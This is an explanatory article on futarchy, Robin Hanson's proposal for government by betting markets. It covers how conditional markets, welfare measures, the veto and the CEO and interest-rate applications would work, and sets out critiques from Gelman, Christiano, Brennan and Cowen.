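# Futarchy and other institutions that vote on values and bet on beliefs

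## What is futarchy, and why was it proposed?

Futarchy is a form of government in which people would "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". Elected representatives would define and measure national welfare, and betting markets would determine which policies are likely to raise it.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, proposed futarchy in 2000. No country is governed by it yet. The fullest early statement of the idea is *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (Hanson, 2007).

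Hanson argues that democracies now use one process to decide both what they value and what policies would do. A parliament debating a carbon tax, for example, argues about both how much a cleaner environment is worth and how the tax would affect emissions and wages. Under futarchy, the parliament would decide only how heavily the environment counts in a welfare measure, an official number that agencies would publish afterward. People trading for profit would assess the tax's effects by betting on what that number will be. Hanson intends futarchy to be ideologically neutral. It could produce extreme socialism or a minimal state, depending on what voters ask for and what traders think would achieve it.

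### A price that works as a probability

Futarchy relies on prediction markets, where people trade contracts whose payment depends on a future event. In Hanson's example, a contract pays $1 if the Democrats win the 2008 US presidential election and nothing if they lose. A bank can issue this contract without risk by selling it together with a second contract, which pays $1 if the Democrats do not win, and charging $1 for the pair. The bank then pays out $1 whoever wins. Buyers can trade the two contracts separately.

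Suppose a contract that pays $1 if the Democrats win trades at $0.70. A trader who puts the chance of a Democratic win at 80 percent values the contract at $0.80, and so expects to gain ten cents on each one they buy. A trader who puts the chance at 60 percent can expect the same gain from the mirror contract, which pays $1 if the Democrats lose, because it costs about $0.30 and is worth $0.40 to them. The first trader's purchases push the price of the Democratic contract up, and the second trader's push it down. The price settles when nobody with money to stake sees a profit worth taking, and in that sense $0.70 is a collective estimate of 70 percent.

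A speculator is anyone who trades because they think a price is wrong. They can hold the contract until the exchange settles it by declaring the outcome and paying the holders, or sell it before then. In *Prediction Markets, with Robin Hanson*, a 2026 Cato Institute interview, Hanson points out that a trader who expects news to raise the price can buy now and sell once the news is out. Either way, whoever first moves the price in the right direction makes the profit.

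The price only approximates a probability, as Hanson admits in a footnote, because a dollar may be worth more to people in one outcome than in the other. If a contract pays out in a recession, when money is short, people may pay more for it than the odds alone justify, and the price will then overstate the chance of a recession. The economist Charles Manski objected in 2004 that little theory supported reading prices as probabilities. In reply, *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* derived conditions under which the price equals the average of traders' beliefs, and showed that the two are usually close under a broad class of models. How close depends on how much traders dislike risk and how widely their beliefs vary. The price is therefore a fair summary of what traders believe, but it is useful only to the extent that they know something about the outcome.

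People now routinely read prices this way. The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026) says that a $0.60 price is commonly taken to mean a 60 percent chance, at least where trading is active. US exchanges listed about five new contracts of this kind a year between 2006 and 2020, then 131 in 2021 and roughly 1,600 in 2025. The CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), a draft rule from the federal futures regulator, puts the 2025 volume on registered prediction markets above $25 billion.

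Little of that money goes toward policy questions. Sport reportedly makes up more than 85 percent of trading on Kalshi, one of the largest exchanges. Hanson told the Cato Institute that such companies make their money from traders who want fun or protection against risk, so those traders' tastes determine which questions get a market. He wants the people who need an answer to pay for it by subsidising a market on their question. He thinks the boom has made prediction markets cheaper and more familiar, but it is far from what he wanted.

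### Three assumptions

Hanson rests the case for futarchy on three assumptions. The first is that democracies fail largely because they do not combine enough of the information that people separately hold. The second is that speculative markets are the best general institution we have for combining it. The third is that we can tell, after the fact, rich happy nations from poor miserable ones.

His argument about democracy begins by defining a bad policy as one that in effect hurts most voters. Suppose voters would have rejected such a policy if they had all known it was bad, and somebody did know or could have found out. Then the country's institutions failed to get people to acquire and share that knowledge.

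In *Futarchy*, a short manifesto on his university page, Hanson argues that natural resources and human abilities cannot explain most of the gap in wealth between nations. He thinks much of the gap comes from poor countries, many of them democracies, adopting policies that hurt nearly everyone who lives there. He says that some people typically understood these policies well and had good reasons to oppose them beforehand. The longer paper adds smaller pieces of evidence. Only 29 percent of American adults could name their congressman. Policy on tariffs and immigration is often closer to public opinion than to expert advice. Better-educated people lean towards the experts' views on such subjects, and age, income and ideology do not account for the difference.

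Hanson also reports the evidence against his view. The political scientists Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro concluded in 1992 that American public opinion as a whole is stable and sensible on most domestic matters. In theory, voters can also be ignorant without doing much harm. Their random errors cancel out in a large electorate, and if they punished incumbents whenever their own lives went worse than expected, politicians would have enough reason to govern well. Hanson replies that people do not vote very selfishly. They try to judge what is good for the country, which requires information they lack.

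The weakest step in the argument is from "experts knew" to "information was missing". A tariff can survive because the industry behind it lobbies hard, even when its cost is well known. Hanson grants that failures of commitment and coordination also cause bad policy, but he finds it hard to imagine nations adopting so much of it if everyone knew it was bad. He may be right, but this is a judgment about how voters would behave, and he offers no test of it. He also makes a more modest claim, that even if ignorance is not the main problem, futarchy might be worth having so long as it made the main problem no worse. Legislators would still control the welfare measure, and could use it to give extra weight to the interests of a group strong enough to overthrow the government.

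Even if experts often know better, Hanson rejects putting them in charge of government, because they might serve themselves and would soon stop being the people who know most. An official advisory role has similar drawbacks. He notes that governments that consult academics often do so to justify decisions they have already made.

With a market, nobody has to decide who the experts are. People who know they are ignorant have a reason to stay out, and people who wrongly think they are informed lose money until they stop. Credentials and rank do not matter. In one example, Hanson imagines a company where a junior employee, Disgruntled Jones, believes the firm would be worth more without its chief executive. Jones could hardly say so in a meeting, but he could bet on it anonymously and make money if the firm dismissed its chief and prospered as a result.

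Hanson concedes that markets have bubbles and overprice long shots, but he judges them by whether another institution does better on the same question at the same time. He cites comparisons in which betting prices were more accurate than racetrack tipsters, opinion polls and company sales forecasts. He also admits that, as of 2007, nobody had directly compared market estimates with those of academic-style institutions. That comparison mattered most for futarchy because the plan would take questions of fact away from expert advisers.

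The assumption about measurement is needed because bets must settle on a measured outcome. Hanson does not think a government can know what is good for each citizen, but many uncertainties about individuals cancel out across millions of people. It seems reasonably clear, for example, that Ethiopians are on average less satisfied with their lives than Swedes. Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces, already captures some of this. Hanson expects that statisticians could add lifespan, leisure, the environment and perhaps direct measures of happiness if they had more money and the full attention of legislators.

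Hanson then addresses his fellow economists, many of whom recommend policies because statistical studies suggest that those policies raise GDP. He argues that anyone who does this should be just as willing to follow a market that predicts higher GDP. If the study is persuasive, speculators will have read it and been persuaded, and if they disagree with it, they probably have good reasons. This argument won't persuade people who never trusted GDP as a guide to policy, and it assumes that speculators weigh evidence at least as well as the economists who produced it.

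The proposal follows from these three assumptions. Markets are good at pooling information, which democracies do badly, and a published measure of national welfare gives traders something to bet on. Traders would therefore bet on national welfare under each option, and the exchange would refund every bet on an option the government did not take. A proposal would become law when market prices clearly implied higher welfare with it than without it.

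### From advice to government

In the 1980s, Hanson worked on the side with Xanadu, a project to build something like the World Wide Web, whose members hoped to improve public debate by making criticism easy to find. He began to doubt that this would be enough and turned to betting markets, at first on topics in the news. According to *My Best Idea* (Hanson, 2026), he changed his mind about the topics as a graduate student at the California Institute of Technology in the mid-1990s, when he learned the standard method for calculating the value of information. By that method, information is valuable mainly when it can change a particular decision. Given the old finding that speculative markets gather information well, the most valuable markets should be those that estimate the results of each option in a decision someone is about to make.

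Hanson posted the idea on 25 April 1996. His example in *Policy Markets* was whether the United States was more likely to go to war if voters re-elected Bill Clinton. People would place two sets of bets on war, one void if Clinton lost and the other void if he won, and voters could compare the prices. This is a decision market, which has one market for each option and uses their prices to inform or determine a choice.

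The journal article "Decision Markets" followed in 1999. Hanson recalls in *Futarchy Details* that its main example was whether laws that let people carry concealed firearms change the murder rate, a question he thinks statistical studies still have not settled. At this stage he proposed the markets only as a source of advice. His slides for a talk that October, *Decision Markets* (1999), present them as a reform of the "policy-advice industry" of journalists, academics and advocates. The slides also express his hope that the public would come to defer to market prices and that politicians would then have to do so too, at least in part.

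Futarchy went further and wrote the deference into the constitution. In the first version of his paper, *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2000), Hanson called this an extreme proposal, meant to test how far the idea could be taken. That version discussed thirty-one design issues, and the 2007 revision discussed thirty-three, each phrased as an objection with a reply. The *Journal of Political Philosophy* published the paper six years later (Hanson 2013).

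### An engineer's proposal

Hanson does not claim in any of these versions to show that futarchy works. He contrasts how a scientist and an engineer would approach a new institution. The scientist, or a caricature of one, keeps quiet until there is direct evidence or well-supported theory, and a radical new form of government can have neither. The engineer will work on a concept with a five percent chance of success if success would be worth thirty times the effort, because the attempt then returns 1.5 times the effort on average. Hanson aims only to make futarchy look promising enough to justify the next prototype.

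Hanson proposed testing futarchy in stages, starting with mathematical models and simulations, then laboratory experiments, then trials on important decisions in a company. A public agency might follow, and he thought a central bank was a good candidate because people largely agree on what they want from monetary policy but disagree about how to get it. A nation would come last. The order matters because testing an unproven method makes sense only while a failed trial does little harm. A company that tries the method on one decision can absorb a bad result far more easily than a country that has rewritten its constitution.

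Hanson's position has changed little. In 2026 he told the Cato Institute that he does not propose using futarchy for government right away, and wants to start with small tests and move to larger ones if those succeed. In *My Best Idea* he says that only concrete trials can find the messy details that would make the idea work. For decades, few organisations were willing to run such trials, because decisions inside organisations are usually political. The first few have appeared only in recent years.

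Most of the thirty-three objections concern rules that people could adjust through trials, such as who may propose a policy or how large a price difference should count. Two others concern what a price means and would remain even if every trader were honest and well informed.

One is whether the prices can guide a decision. Companies in trouble are more likely to dismiss their chief executive, so traders might value the shares lower in the event of a dismissal, even if the dismissal would help. In his 1999 slides, Hanson described a version of this problem in which the decision-maker knows more than the traders. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, he accepts that prices can mislead badly when new information may arrive between the trading and the decision. He maintains that careful timing avoids this, but his critics think the problem is more fundamental.

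The other concerns outcomes that would destroy the market. A bet on human extinction cannot pay anyone, so prices reflect only futures in which someone survives to be paid. A policy that made people richer but added a small chance of killing everyone could therefore look like an improvement. Hanson recognized this in 2007 and suggested that the welfare measure include official estimates of how likely destruction had been in the years the country survived. However, the country's survival would not show whether those estimates were right.

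## How would a policy be approved, step by step?

Futarchy compares two futures, one with a proposed policy and one without it, but statisticians can measure only the one that happens. Hanson gets an estimate for each future from a conditional market, in which the exchange cancels and refunds every trade unless a stated condition comes true.

### Bets that count only under a condition

Hanson introduces the idea with his contract on a Democratic win in 2008. Suppose people trade it on the condition that Hillary Clinton is the party's nominee. If someone else wins the nomination, buyers get their money back, so they can ignore that possibility when they decide what to pay. A price of $0.60 means traders give the Democrats a 60 percent chance of winning if Clinton is the nominee. A party could run one such market for each contender and compare the prices. The Iowa Electronic Markets, a small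 real-money exchange, offered something close to this in 1996. Its prices implied that Bob Dole, the eventual Republican nominee, was a weak choice against Bill Clinton, because traders always expected some other Republican to win a larger share of the vote.

A market on a policy works in the same way, except that traders estimate a quantity. In this example, W is national welfare, which officials scale to run from 0 to 1. N is adopting the new policy, and Q is keeping the status quo. One contract, "pays $W if N", pays 70 cents if the policy passes and welfare turns out to be 0.70, and nothing if the policy fails. Traders exchange it for some fraction of a second contract, "pays $1 if N".

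That fraction is an estimate of E[W|N], the expected value of welfare given that the policy passes. If the policy has probability p of passing, the contract "pays $1 if N" is worth p dollars, and "pays $W if N" is worth p × E[W|N] dollars. Dividing the second value by the first gives the fair rate of exchange, E[W|N]. The p cancels out, so in principle the rate doesn't depend on how likely the policy is to pass. A matching pair of contracts for the status quo gives E[W|Q]. If E[W|N] is clearly higher than E[W|Q], traders expect the country to do better with the policy, although critics dispute whether the difference measures the policy's effect.

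As Hanson noted in 1996, trading one contract for another also means that the exchange doesn't have to reverse any trades if the policy fails, because the contracts on both sides become worthless. The bank issues its $1 contracts in pairs, as it did for the election, giving out one "pays $1 if N" and one "pays $1 if Q" for every dollar it takes in.

### One proposal, from filing to payment

Suppose an association of importers wants the country to abolish its tariffs. It starts by paying a fee. In a footnote, Hanson suggests $100,000, with ten times that amount paid back if the proposal passes. Filing is then worthwhile for anyone who puts the chance of approval above 10 percent, since a one-in-ten chance of $1 million is worth $100,000. The fee is there because proposals take up people's attention. Market prices cannot account for that attention, because people study the bill before anyone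 knows whether it will pass.

The bill must name a short period during which it can pass. It must also set out what people have to do to comply, what happens to those who don't, and which existing laws it replaces. It can name an interpreter, much as a contract can name an arbitrator, and the courts settle whatever remains unclear. Vague drafting can reduce a bill's chance of passing, because traders who suspect that the bill hides something harmful will offer less for assets that pay out according to welfare if it passes.

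Trading then opens. Say the price of welfare is 0.62 if the tariffs go and 0.58 if they stay. In each market, the best offer to sell is 0.01 above the best offer to buy, a difference called the spread. Ana, a trader, thinks welfare would reach 0.70 under free trade. She gives the bank $100 and receives 100 contracts that pay $1 each if the bill passes and 100 that pay $1 each if it fails. She then swaps 62 of the first kind for 100 contracts that pay $W each if the bill passes, and keeps the other 38. Leaving aside the half-cent or so that the spread costs her on each contract, she can end up in any of these positions:

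| What happens | What Ana receives | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Bill passes, welfare is 0.70 | 100 × $0.70 + 38 × $1 = $108 | $8 gain |
| Bill passes, welfare is 0.55 | 100 × $0.55 + 38 × $1 = $93 | $7 loss |
| Bill fails | 100 × $1 = $100 | none |

The last row shows the refund. While she waits, Ana can use her other 100 contracts to bet on welfare under the status quo. The same $100 then backs two bets, only one of which will count.

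The refund also weakens the incentive to study unlikely proposals. If a bill has a 2 percent chance of passing, someone who researches it can expect to be paid for the work one time in fifty. Hanson admits that people who are right about an unpopular idea may never get to prove it. He suggests that they try the idea on a smaller scale first, or bet on other questions where the same insight applies.

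The next step is to test whether 0.62 is clearly higher than 0.58. Hanson's illustrative standard is that the gap must average at least twice both spreads in each of two consecutive weeks. Twice 0.01 is 0.02, so a gap of 0.04 is enough. It would just be enough even if the rule meant doubling the sum of the two spreads. If the gap averaged 0.04 in the first week and 0.01 in the second, the bill would fail. The standard also offers some protection against thin markets, where so little is traded that small trades move the price. Spreads tend to be wide in such markets, so the bill needs a bigger lead.

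If the gap holds for both weeks and no veto applies, the bill becomes law at once and the importers collect their $1 million. The payoff of Ana's contracts now depends only on national welfare, and she can sell them the same day or keep them until the agencies publish the welfare figure. If traders later change their minds about free trade, someone can propose bringing the tariffs back, and the process starts again.

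### Rival proposals and later revisions

The statistician Andrew Gelman (2005), in *Questions about Futarchy*, worried that a $100,000 fee would shut many people out, and asked what would happen if two conflicting proposals both beat the status quo. Hanson replied in the comments that the simplest approach is to adopt whichever reaches the threshold first. Speculators could then decide whether to approve related proposals or cancel the first one. He also mentioned more complex markets for betting on combinations of proposals. Under the simple approach, a mediocre reform that reaches the threshold first becomes the new status quo, and a better one then has to beat it by a clear margin.

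Hanson has since changed several of these details. In *Futarchy Details*, he prefers to auction a regular slot for proposals, perhaps one a week, where the outcome can be given a cash value. Sponsors of successful proposals would receive a share of the value that the market prices imply. The share would start low, so that the organisation did not overpay for easy, obvious improvements, and later rise to perhaps a third. He would also replace the fixed gap with a statistical test. Analysts would model the two prices as true values plus noise, and a proposal would pass only if chance was unlikely to explain the final difference.

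A simpler version comes from the Ethereum Foundation (2014), which supports the Ethereum blockchain. In its example, a government is considering a bank bailout, and traders buy and sell two tokens, one for each option. Each token pays $1 for every trillion dollars of GDP in ten years. After perhaps two weeks of trading, the government chooses the option whose token had the higher average price. This always produces a decision, but because the rule requires no minimum gap between the two prices, random price movements could settle a close contest.

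Hanson also noticed that a good proposal could fail because everyone expects it to pass eventually. If traders think the government will drop its tariffs next month anyway, they will expect rejecting the bill today to make little difference to welfare, and the two prices will be close together. His solution is to use the market for two decisions. The first is whether to commit to not adopting the policy for a long time if it fails in the second. With that commitment in place, rejection would mean a long delay, and the second pair of prices should reflect its effect on welfare.

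All of this assumes that Ana can find someone to trade with. Hanson expects some people to trade because they want to influence the decision, and others to trade against them for profit. He would also pay a subsidy, because those motives may not be enough. Hanson's *Issues In Information Market Design* describes a case where one person has information about a question and everyone else knows they have none. Nobody will take the other side of that person's bet, so the price never reflects the information. A subsidised automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy and sell, would accept the bet. It would lose money on average, and the money would go to people who brought new information.

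### The veto

If legislators define welfare badly, traders would have an incentive to approve policies that exploit the mistake. The legislature could correct the definition, but perhaps only after a harmful and expensive policy had passed. Hanson therefore includes a veto in what he calls the basic rule of futarchy.

Under this rule, a proposal becomes law immediately if it meets two conditions. First, prices in a valid market must clearly imply that the proposal would raise national welfare under today's definition. Second, there must be no valid market whose prices clearly imply that it would lower national welfare under the definition in force after a set delay, such as a year.

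Suppose the official welfare measure in Ana's country leaves out air quality, and free trade would bring in cheap coal. A trader who notices this can bet that the legislature will add air quality to the measure within a year. In the veto market, contracts pay according to whatever definition is official by then. If welfare contracts trade there at 0.54 with the bill and 0.58 without it, the bill fails, even though it won under today's definition.

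Traders estimate now what the later definition will be, so the veto does not delay every bill by a year. But it gives an advantage to legislators who know in advance how the definition is likely to change. Hanson thinks avoiding bad decisions may be worth this drawback.

### What a winning bet pays

Hanson's simplest measure of welfare is an average of the square root of GDP in every future year, with later years discounted by a few percent annually. At 3 percent, a year about 23 years from now would count half as much as the present one. The square root makes extra output matter less as a country gets richer. Raising GDP from 100 to 121 units increases the square root from 10 to 11, but a country at 400 units must reach 441 to gain one point. The measure also penalises instability. A country whose GDP alternates between 64 and 144 has an average score of 10, while one whose GDP stays at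 the mean of 104 scores about 10.2.

A slightly more complex version splits GDP by group of citizens, takes the square root of each group's share and adds the results. This measure rewards equality, since two groups with 100 and 400 units score 30, while two groups with 250 each score about 31.6. Legislators could also give some groups more weight, which Hanson notes could produce either affirmative action or discrimination. They could even count the welfare of foreigners and animals.

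An average over all future years is never complete, so officials need a way to settle the bets. Hanson suggests averaging annual welfare over the next twenty years and adding a weighted figure for welfare as officials will define it when that period ends. Easier still, each year's total could combine that year's welfare with the following year's total, as officials will define it then. Agencies would have to keep publishing figures under old definitions for as long as anyone held bets on them.

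Few people would leave cash in a bet for twenty years, so Hanson would have traders bet in a base asset that earns a competitive return, such as inflation-indexed government bonds or shares in a broad stock index fund. In his example, if welfare comes out at 0.127, each contract pays 0.127 index fund shares. If Ana had started with 100 shares instead of $100, she would have finished with 108 or 93 of them and earned the market's return in the meantime. A smaller problem with this approach is that market prices give too little weight to prosperous futures, because investors tend to value a payment less when asset prices are high. Hanson says the welfare measure and the base asset should ideally correct for this, but he doesn't explain how.

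### Courts and constitutional limits

A policy that passes overrides any conflicting law except the constitution. Courts could reject policies that violate a bill of rights. They could also reject policies that would substantially change how agencies define or measure welfare, because traders would otherwise approve a bill that improved only the statistics.

Legislators might also cheat in the opposite direction. To get a particular road, they could write a large bonus into the welfare measure that applies only if the road is built, and traders would then have to agree that the road raised welfare. Hanson would let courts strike down such definitions, as they already enforce a rule against tax laws that single out one person too directly. He would also rely on the public to find them scandalous. If both safeguards failed, he argues, the result would be something like ordinary democracy.

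Legislators could also protect rights by counting violations and giving them a large negative weight in the welfare measure. This is weaker than a constitutional ban because a policy that violated rights could still pass if traders expected large enough gains elsewhere, whereas a court could reject it whatever the market prices were. Relying on the constitution would give judges much discretion, since they would have to decide when a definition of welfare effectively prescribes a policy.

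### Narrower measures for smaller decisions

No single stadium would change a whole nation's welfare by 0.02, so a market on national welfare could never approve one. Hanson proposes that the market instead approve a general policy for deciding about stadiums, since a better way of choosing all of them might have a noticeable effect on the nation. That policy might approve any stadium that traders expect to raise regional welfare or make a profit. He calls this approach recursion, and it produces nested regimes, in which the most basic rules authorise more specialised ones.

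Defence could have its own regime that bases decisions on the chances of deterring or winning a war. Because public prices would reveal military plans, the regime could restrict trading to a few people, or use another institution that traders expected to make good military policy. Ordinary speculators could still overrule the regime in a specific case if they thought the benefit outweighed the loss of secrecy.

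With nesting, the founders also do not have to get every setting right. They could start with a $10 million fee and require a price gap to last a full year. Traders could then approve a second set of rules with a $10,000 fee and a one-week test, if they expected the extra proposals to improve welfare overall. If a week proved too short, a bill at the basic level could extend the test to two. The founders' caution would therefore mostly delay good settings. Someone would still have to choose the first set of rules without any prices to consult.

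Hanson calls limiting redistribution the hardest design issue he knows of. He has more recently proposed doing this with rules at a deeper level, where changes are rarer and harder to make. He imagines an organisation that has attracted $100 of investment and wants to maximise its total investment over the next twenty years. Someone offers another $1 in return for 60 percent of the ownership. If nothing else changed, accepting would raise total investment, so the market would approve the deal. Deeper rules could ban such deals, but Hanson is not sure what form those rules should take.

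### Dismissing a chief executive

A company can use the same method with a much simpler measure, its own share price. Hanson proposed this in *Markets for Telling CEOs to Step Down*, the day after he first posted the idea of policy markets in 1996. Each company would have a special market in its shares, and the exchange would cancel all trades in it unless the chief executive stepped down within a year. A price there that stayed well above the ordinary share price would signal that the chief executive should leave. In this early version the signal was only advice, although Hanson hoped that directors who ignored it would have to worry about lawsuits.

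His 2007 paper makes the result binding on an imaginary company, OldTek. One market trades OldTek shares on the condition that the chief executive leaves by the end of the quarter, and another on the condition that they stay. The board must dismiss the chief executive if the best offer to buy in the first market is higher than the best offer to sell in the second for 90 percent of the quarter's last week. The chief executive can trade to defend their job, but only under their own name, so that others can allow for the bias. A real company charter would have to fix a mismatch in the paper's deadlines. The board has until the end of the following quarter to act, but by then the exchange would already have cancelled the trades that triggered the dismissal.

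Twelve years after the original post, Hanson estimated in *If I Had A Million* that a version covering the whole Fortune 500 would cost $1 million. Half would pay for legal and administrative costs, and the rest would subsidise each company's markets with $1,000. He would add a third market on the chance that the chief executive leaves, because the three prices have to agree with the ordinary share price. For example, the shares might trade at $100, with a 20 percent chance of departure and a value of $98 if the chief executive stays. They must then be worth $108 if the chief executive leaves, since 0.8 × $98 + 0.2 × $108 = $100. After a few years, one could compare the returns of companies that did what the markets favoured with those of companies that did not. In 2020 he wrote that he would still spend a million dollars this way.

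Nobody has built these markets, according to *Dump the CEO, Thirty Years Later*, a 2026 article by FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts. FutureSearch instead asked its own AI system to forecast earnings per share three years ahead at eight large companies if the board kept or replaced the chief executive. The median forecast was lower with a replacement in all eight cases, though most of the differences were small compared with the uncertainty. For Tesla, the system forecast earnings of $2.35 a share if Elon Musk stayed and $2.33 if he left, but a share price of $430 if he stayed and $320 if he left. These are one AI system's estimates rather than market prices, but they show how much the choice of measure can matter, even for a single company.

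### Setting interest rates

In Hanson's central-bank scenario, the government would first publish a formula for good economic results. For each of the next forty quarters, his suggested formula takes the growth rate and subtracts unemployment and inflation. To reward stability, it also subtracts a penalty that grows with the size of changes from one quarter to the next. Before that penalty, a quarter with 2 percent growth, 4 percent unemployment and 2 percent inflation would score −4. The government could weight these terms however it liked. Since contracts cannot pay less than zero, it would also have to shift the scale upward.

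Three markets would then run each week, all trading contracts that pay according to this formula. Trades in the first would count only if the bank raised interest rates by one unit at the end of the week, trades in the second only if it lowered them by one unit, and trades in the third only if it left them alone. If the price in the first or second market was consistently higher than in the third, the bank would make the corresponding change. Hanson does not say what would happen if both were higher, though choosing the higher of the two would be an obvious solution.

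Existing markets on interest rates forecast what officials will do, whereas Hanson's traders would estimate how the economy would perform under each choice. Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026), in *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets*, compared forecasts from the exchange Kalshi with surveys and older financial markets, and judged Kalshi's forecasts valuable to researchers and policymakers. According to Axios' *Kalshi prediction market data earns vote of confidence in Fed paper* (2026), Kalshi's prices on the day before each meeting of the US Federal Reserve had a perfect record of predicting its decision on rates. Traders could be right every time even if the officials kept choosing the wrong rate.

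Under his plan, information about the economy that bank officials now receive in private could also become public, so that traders could use it. Economists who wanted a different interest rate, including the bank's own, would have to persuade the traders, who would decide which experts to believe.

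## Can a vote on goals be kept apart from judgments of fact?

Under Hanson's plan for a central bank, the government would set the goal and traders would set the interest rate. Futarchy would extend that division to a whole state. It is one of several hybrid institutions in which the public sets goals and a market or an expert panel judges how to reach them. Law professor Michael Abramowicz's rival scheme, predictocracy, also puts prediction markets at the centre of government. He wrote on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy that he prefers predictocracy mainly because he has doubts about conditional markets.

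A hybrid institution works only if people can say what they want without first agreeing on what each policy would do. If they can't, their votes on goals will partly be guesses about facts, and the experts or traders will make choices about values that nobody elected them to make.

### Citizens in the driver's seat

In *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State* (2015), the philosopher Thomas Christiano proposes a similar division without markets. Citizens choose society's aims, and legislators, officials and experts devise the means. He thinks ordinary citizens, who have jobs and families to attend to, cannot learn enough economics and sociology to choose between policies. The aims must be fairly definite, and citizens must also decide how to trade them off when they conflict. He leaves these choices to citizens because people disagree so much about values that no test of moral expertise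 could win general acceptance. In his view, people may privately follow a neighbour they think wiser, but the state may not give that neighbour extra power.

Christiano then needs some way to make the experts pursue the citizens' aims and not their own. Prijić-Samaržija (2015), in *The Division of Epistemic Labor in Democracy*, sets out the four mechanisms he relies on:

- **Solidarity:** citizens rely on experts who share their background and political aims.
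- **Overlapping understanding:** people with part of an expert's training can follow enough of the reasoning to notice dishonesty. An economist on a party's staff, for example, can read academic work that the party's leader cannot.
- **Competition:** experts attached to rival parties look for evidence that the others have left out.
- **Sanctions:** experts who turn out to be incompetent or unfaithful lose their credibility, their political support and sometimes their posts.

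Christiano originally thought it was enough for these mechanisms to work, even if citizens could not tell whether they did. Prijić-Samaržija objected that this would require people to obey decisions on blind trust. He accepted her point, and now says that citizens need reasonable grounds for confidence and a way to respond when they lose it. He thinks the same mechanisms can provide both. If a party relies on science that most researchers in the field reject, its rivals have a strong incentive to say so, and voters can notice the warning without following the technical argument.

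The political philosopher Jason Brennan, a critic of democracy, doubts that this is enough. In *Values-Only Voting?* (2017), a post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, he compares Christiano's citizens to a yacht owner who tells the captain where to go. The owner can see whether the yacht has reached Bermuda or Haiti. But if voters elect a Full Employment Party and unemployment has doubled four years later, the party may have failed, or it may have done better than anyone else could have in a terrible recession. To tell which, voters would need the knowledge that Christiano says they lack, or skill at picking experts who could tell them.

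Christiano's alarm bells solve only part of this problem. They would warn voters about a party whose economics was seriously deficient, which is all he claims, but not about one with merely mediocre policies. Futarchy instead makes traders pay for their own mistakes, so that voters don't have to check for them. Even so, nobody would learn whether unemployment would have tripled under the policy that traders rejected, because the exchange would refund the bets about that policy.

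### Who can overrule whom

Central banks have operated under a limited version of this division for years. In the Bank of England Act 1998, the British Parliament gave the Bank the objective of price stability. The Treasury defines that objective as an inflation target, which has long been 2 percent and which it can change. A nine-member committee judges the state of the economy and sets interest rates. In extreme economic circumstances, the Treasury can also give the Bank orders on monetary policy, but these lapse within weeks unless Parliament approves them.

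A legislature under futarchy would have less power than this. If it disliked a policy that traders had approved, it could redefine welfare, but it would then have to wait until market prices showed that repeal would raise welfare under the new definition.

| Arrangement | Who sets the goals | Who judges the facts | Who can overrule whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's division of labour | Citizens, by electing parties that share their aims | Legislators and officials, advised by competing experts | Citizens can vote the legislators out |
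| Bank of England | Parliament and the Treasury | A committee of nine | The Treasury can change the target, and can direct policy in an emergency |
| Futarchy | Elected representatives | Speculators | Representatives can redefine welfare, courts can strike down policies, and later prices can reverse earlier ones |

Hanson thinks the elected part of such a government could be slower and less expert than today's parliaments, because values change more slowly than beliefs about policy. He would also want it to be more stable. In theory, some majority will prefer an alternative to almost any policy. Democracies may avoid constantly switching policies partly because voters are ignorant, so better-informed voters might switch more often. Hanson's remedies include staggered terms for legislators and a weaker presidency.

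Even in monetary policy, Hanson's preferred test case, value judgments and judgments of fact are not fully separate. A 2 percent inflation target does not specify how many jobs to sacrifice to bring inflation down a year sooner, so the Bank's committee has to decide for itself how to weigh unemployment against inflation. Under Hanson's plan, the government would have to publish that weight in its formula, so voters could see a value judgment that is now hidden in officials' technical decisions.

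### What is a life worth?

Tyler Cowen, an economist and Hanson's colleague at George Mason, argued in *Where do I disagree with Robin Hanson?* (2007), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, that values and beliefs are not so easily separated. He wrote that he would bet against futarchy succeeding on anything but a very partial basis. He traced the dispute to a philosophical difference, in that he sees Hanson as believing that people can state every meaningful claim precisely in terms of basic facts, while he thinks facts are harder to separate from the theories and frameworks people use.

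Cowen gave no example, but a choice between growth and safety is a fair test. Suppose a country defines welfare as GDP minus a fixed sum for every accidental death, and its legislators must set that sum at either $10 million or $20 million. A proposed factory rule would save 200 lives a year and cost $3 billion in lost output, or $15 million a life. At $10 million a life, the benefit is $2 billion, so the rule lowers measured welfare by $1 billion, while at $20 million the benefit is $4 billion and the rule raises measured welfare by $1 billion.

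In theory, this separates the two jobs completely. Traders estimate the 200 lives and the $3 billion, and legislators can choose the weight without knowing either number. A weight implies a decision whatever a policy costs, which is presumably why Christiano wants citizens to settle trade-offs as well as aims. It also answers Brennan's objection that people cannot sensibly choose between a party for growth and a party for the environment unless they know what each would sacrifice, though the objection does apply to a slogan such as "safety first".

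Choosing a figure such as $20 million itself depends on judgments of fact. A legislator might pick it in the belief that most safety rules cost about $1 million per life saved, then withdraw it on learning that it would close a tenth of the country's factories. The legislator may have corrected a factual mistake or discovered what they really valued, but either way, learning a fact changed the weight they chose. GDP is also partly a means to safety, because richer countries can afford better hospitals and roads. Anyone weighing output against deaths therefore needs some idea of how many deaths the extra output would prevent.

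The formula must also specify how to weigh risk. If it multiplies deaths by a fixed sum, traders will treat a one-in-a-thousand chance of 200,000 deaths the same as 200 certain deaths. People who think the possible disaster should count for more would have to state how much more, as they would when setting a public limit on the risk from AI.

Sometimes learning new facts changes which goals people list, not just how they weight them. Christiano, making a different argument, notes that for a long time people did not think free-wheeling talk about sex in an office could intimidate and silence women. It took decades to develop the concept of sexual harassment and some understanding of its effects. Before then, a legislature sincerely devoted to equality could not have included harassment in its welfare measure.

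Cowen is right that what people value depends on what they believe. But futarchy can work on a weaker assumption than the one he attacks. Legislators need only be able to agree, at any given time, on a measure that is good enough to bet on, and to revise it as they learn. Under Hanson's method, they would start with something like GDP and consider amendments one at a time. Supporters of an amendment would point to choices, real or imagined, that the new definition gets right and the old one gets wrong. Opponents would do the reverse, and the legislators would decide which errors they could best tolerate.

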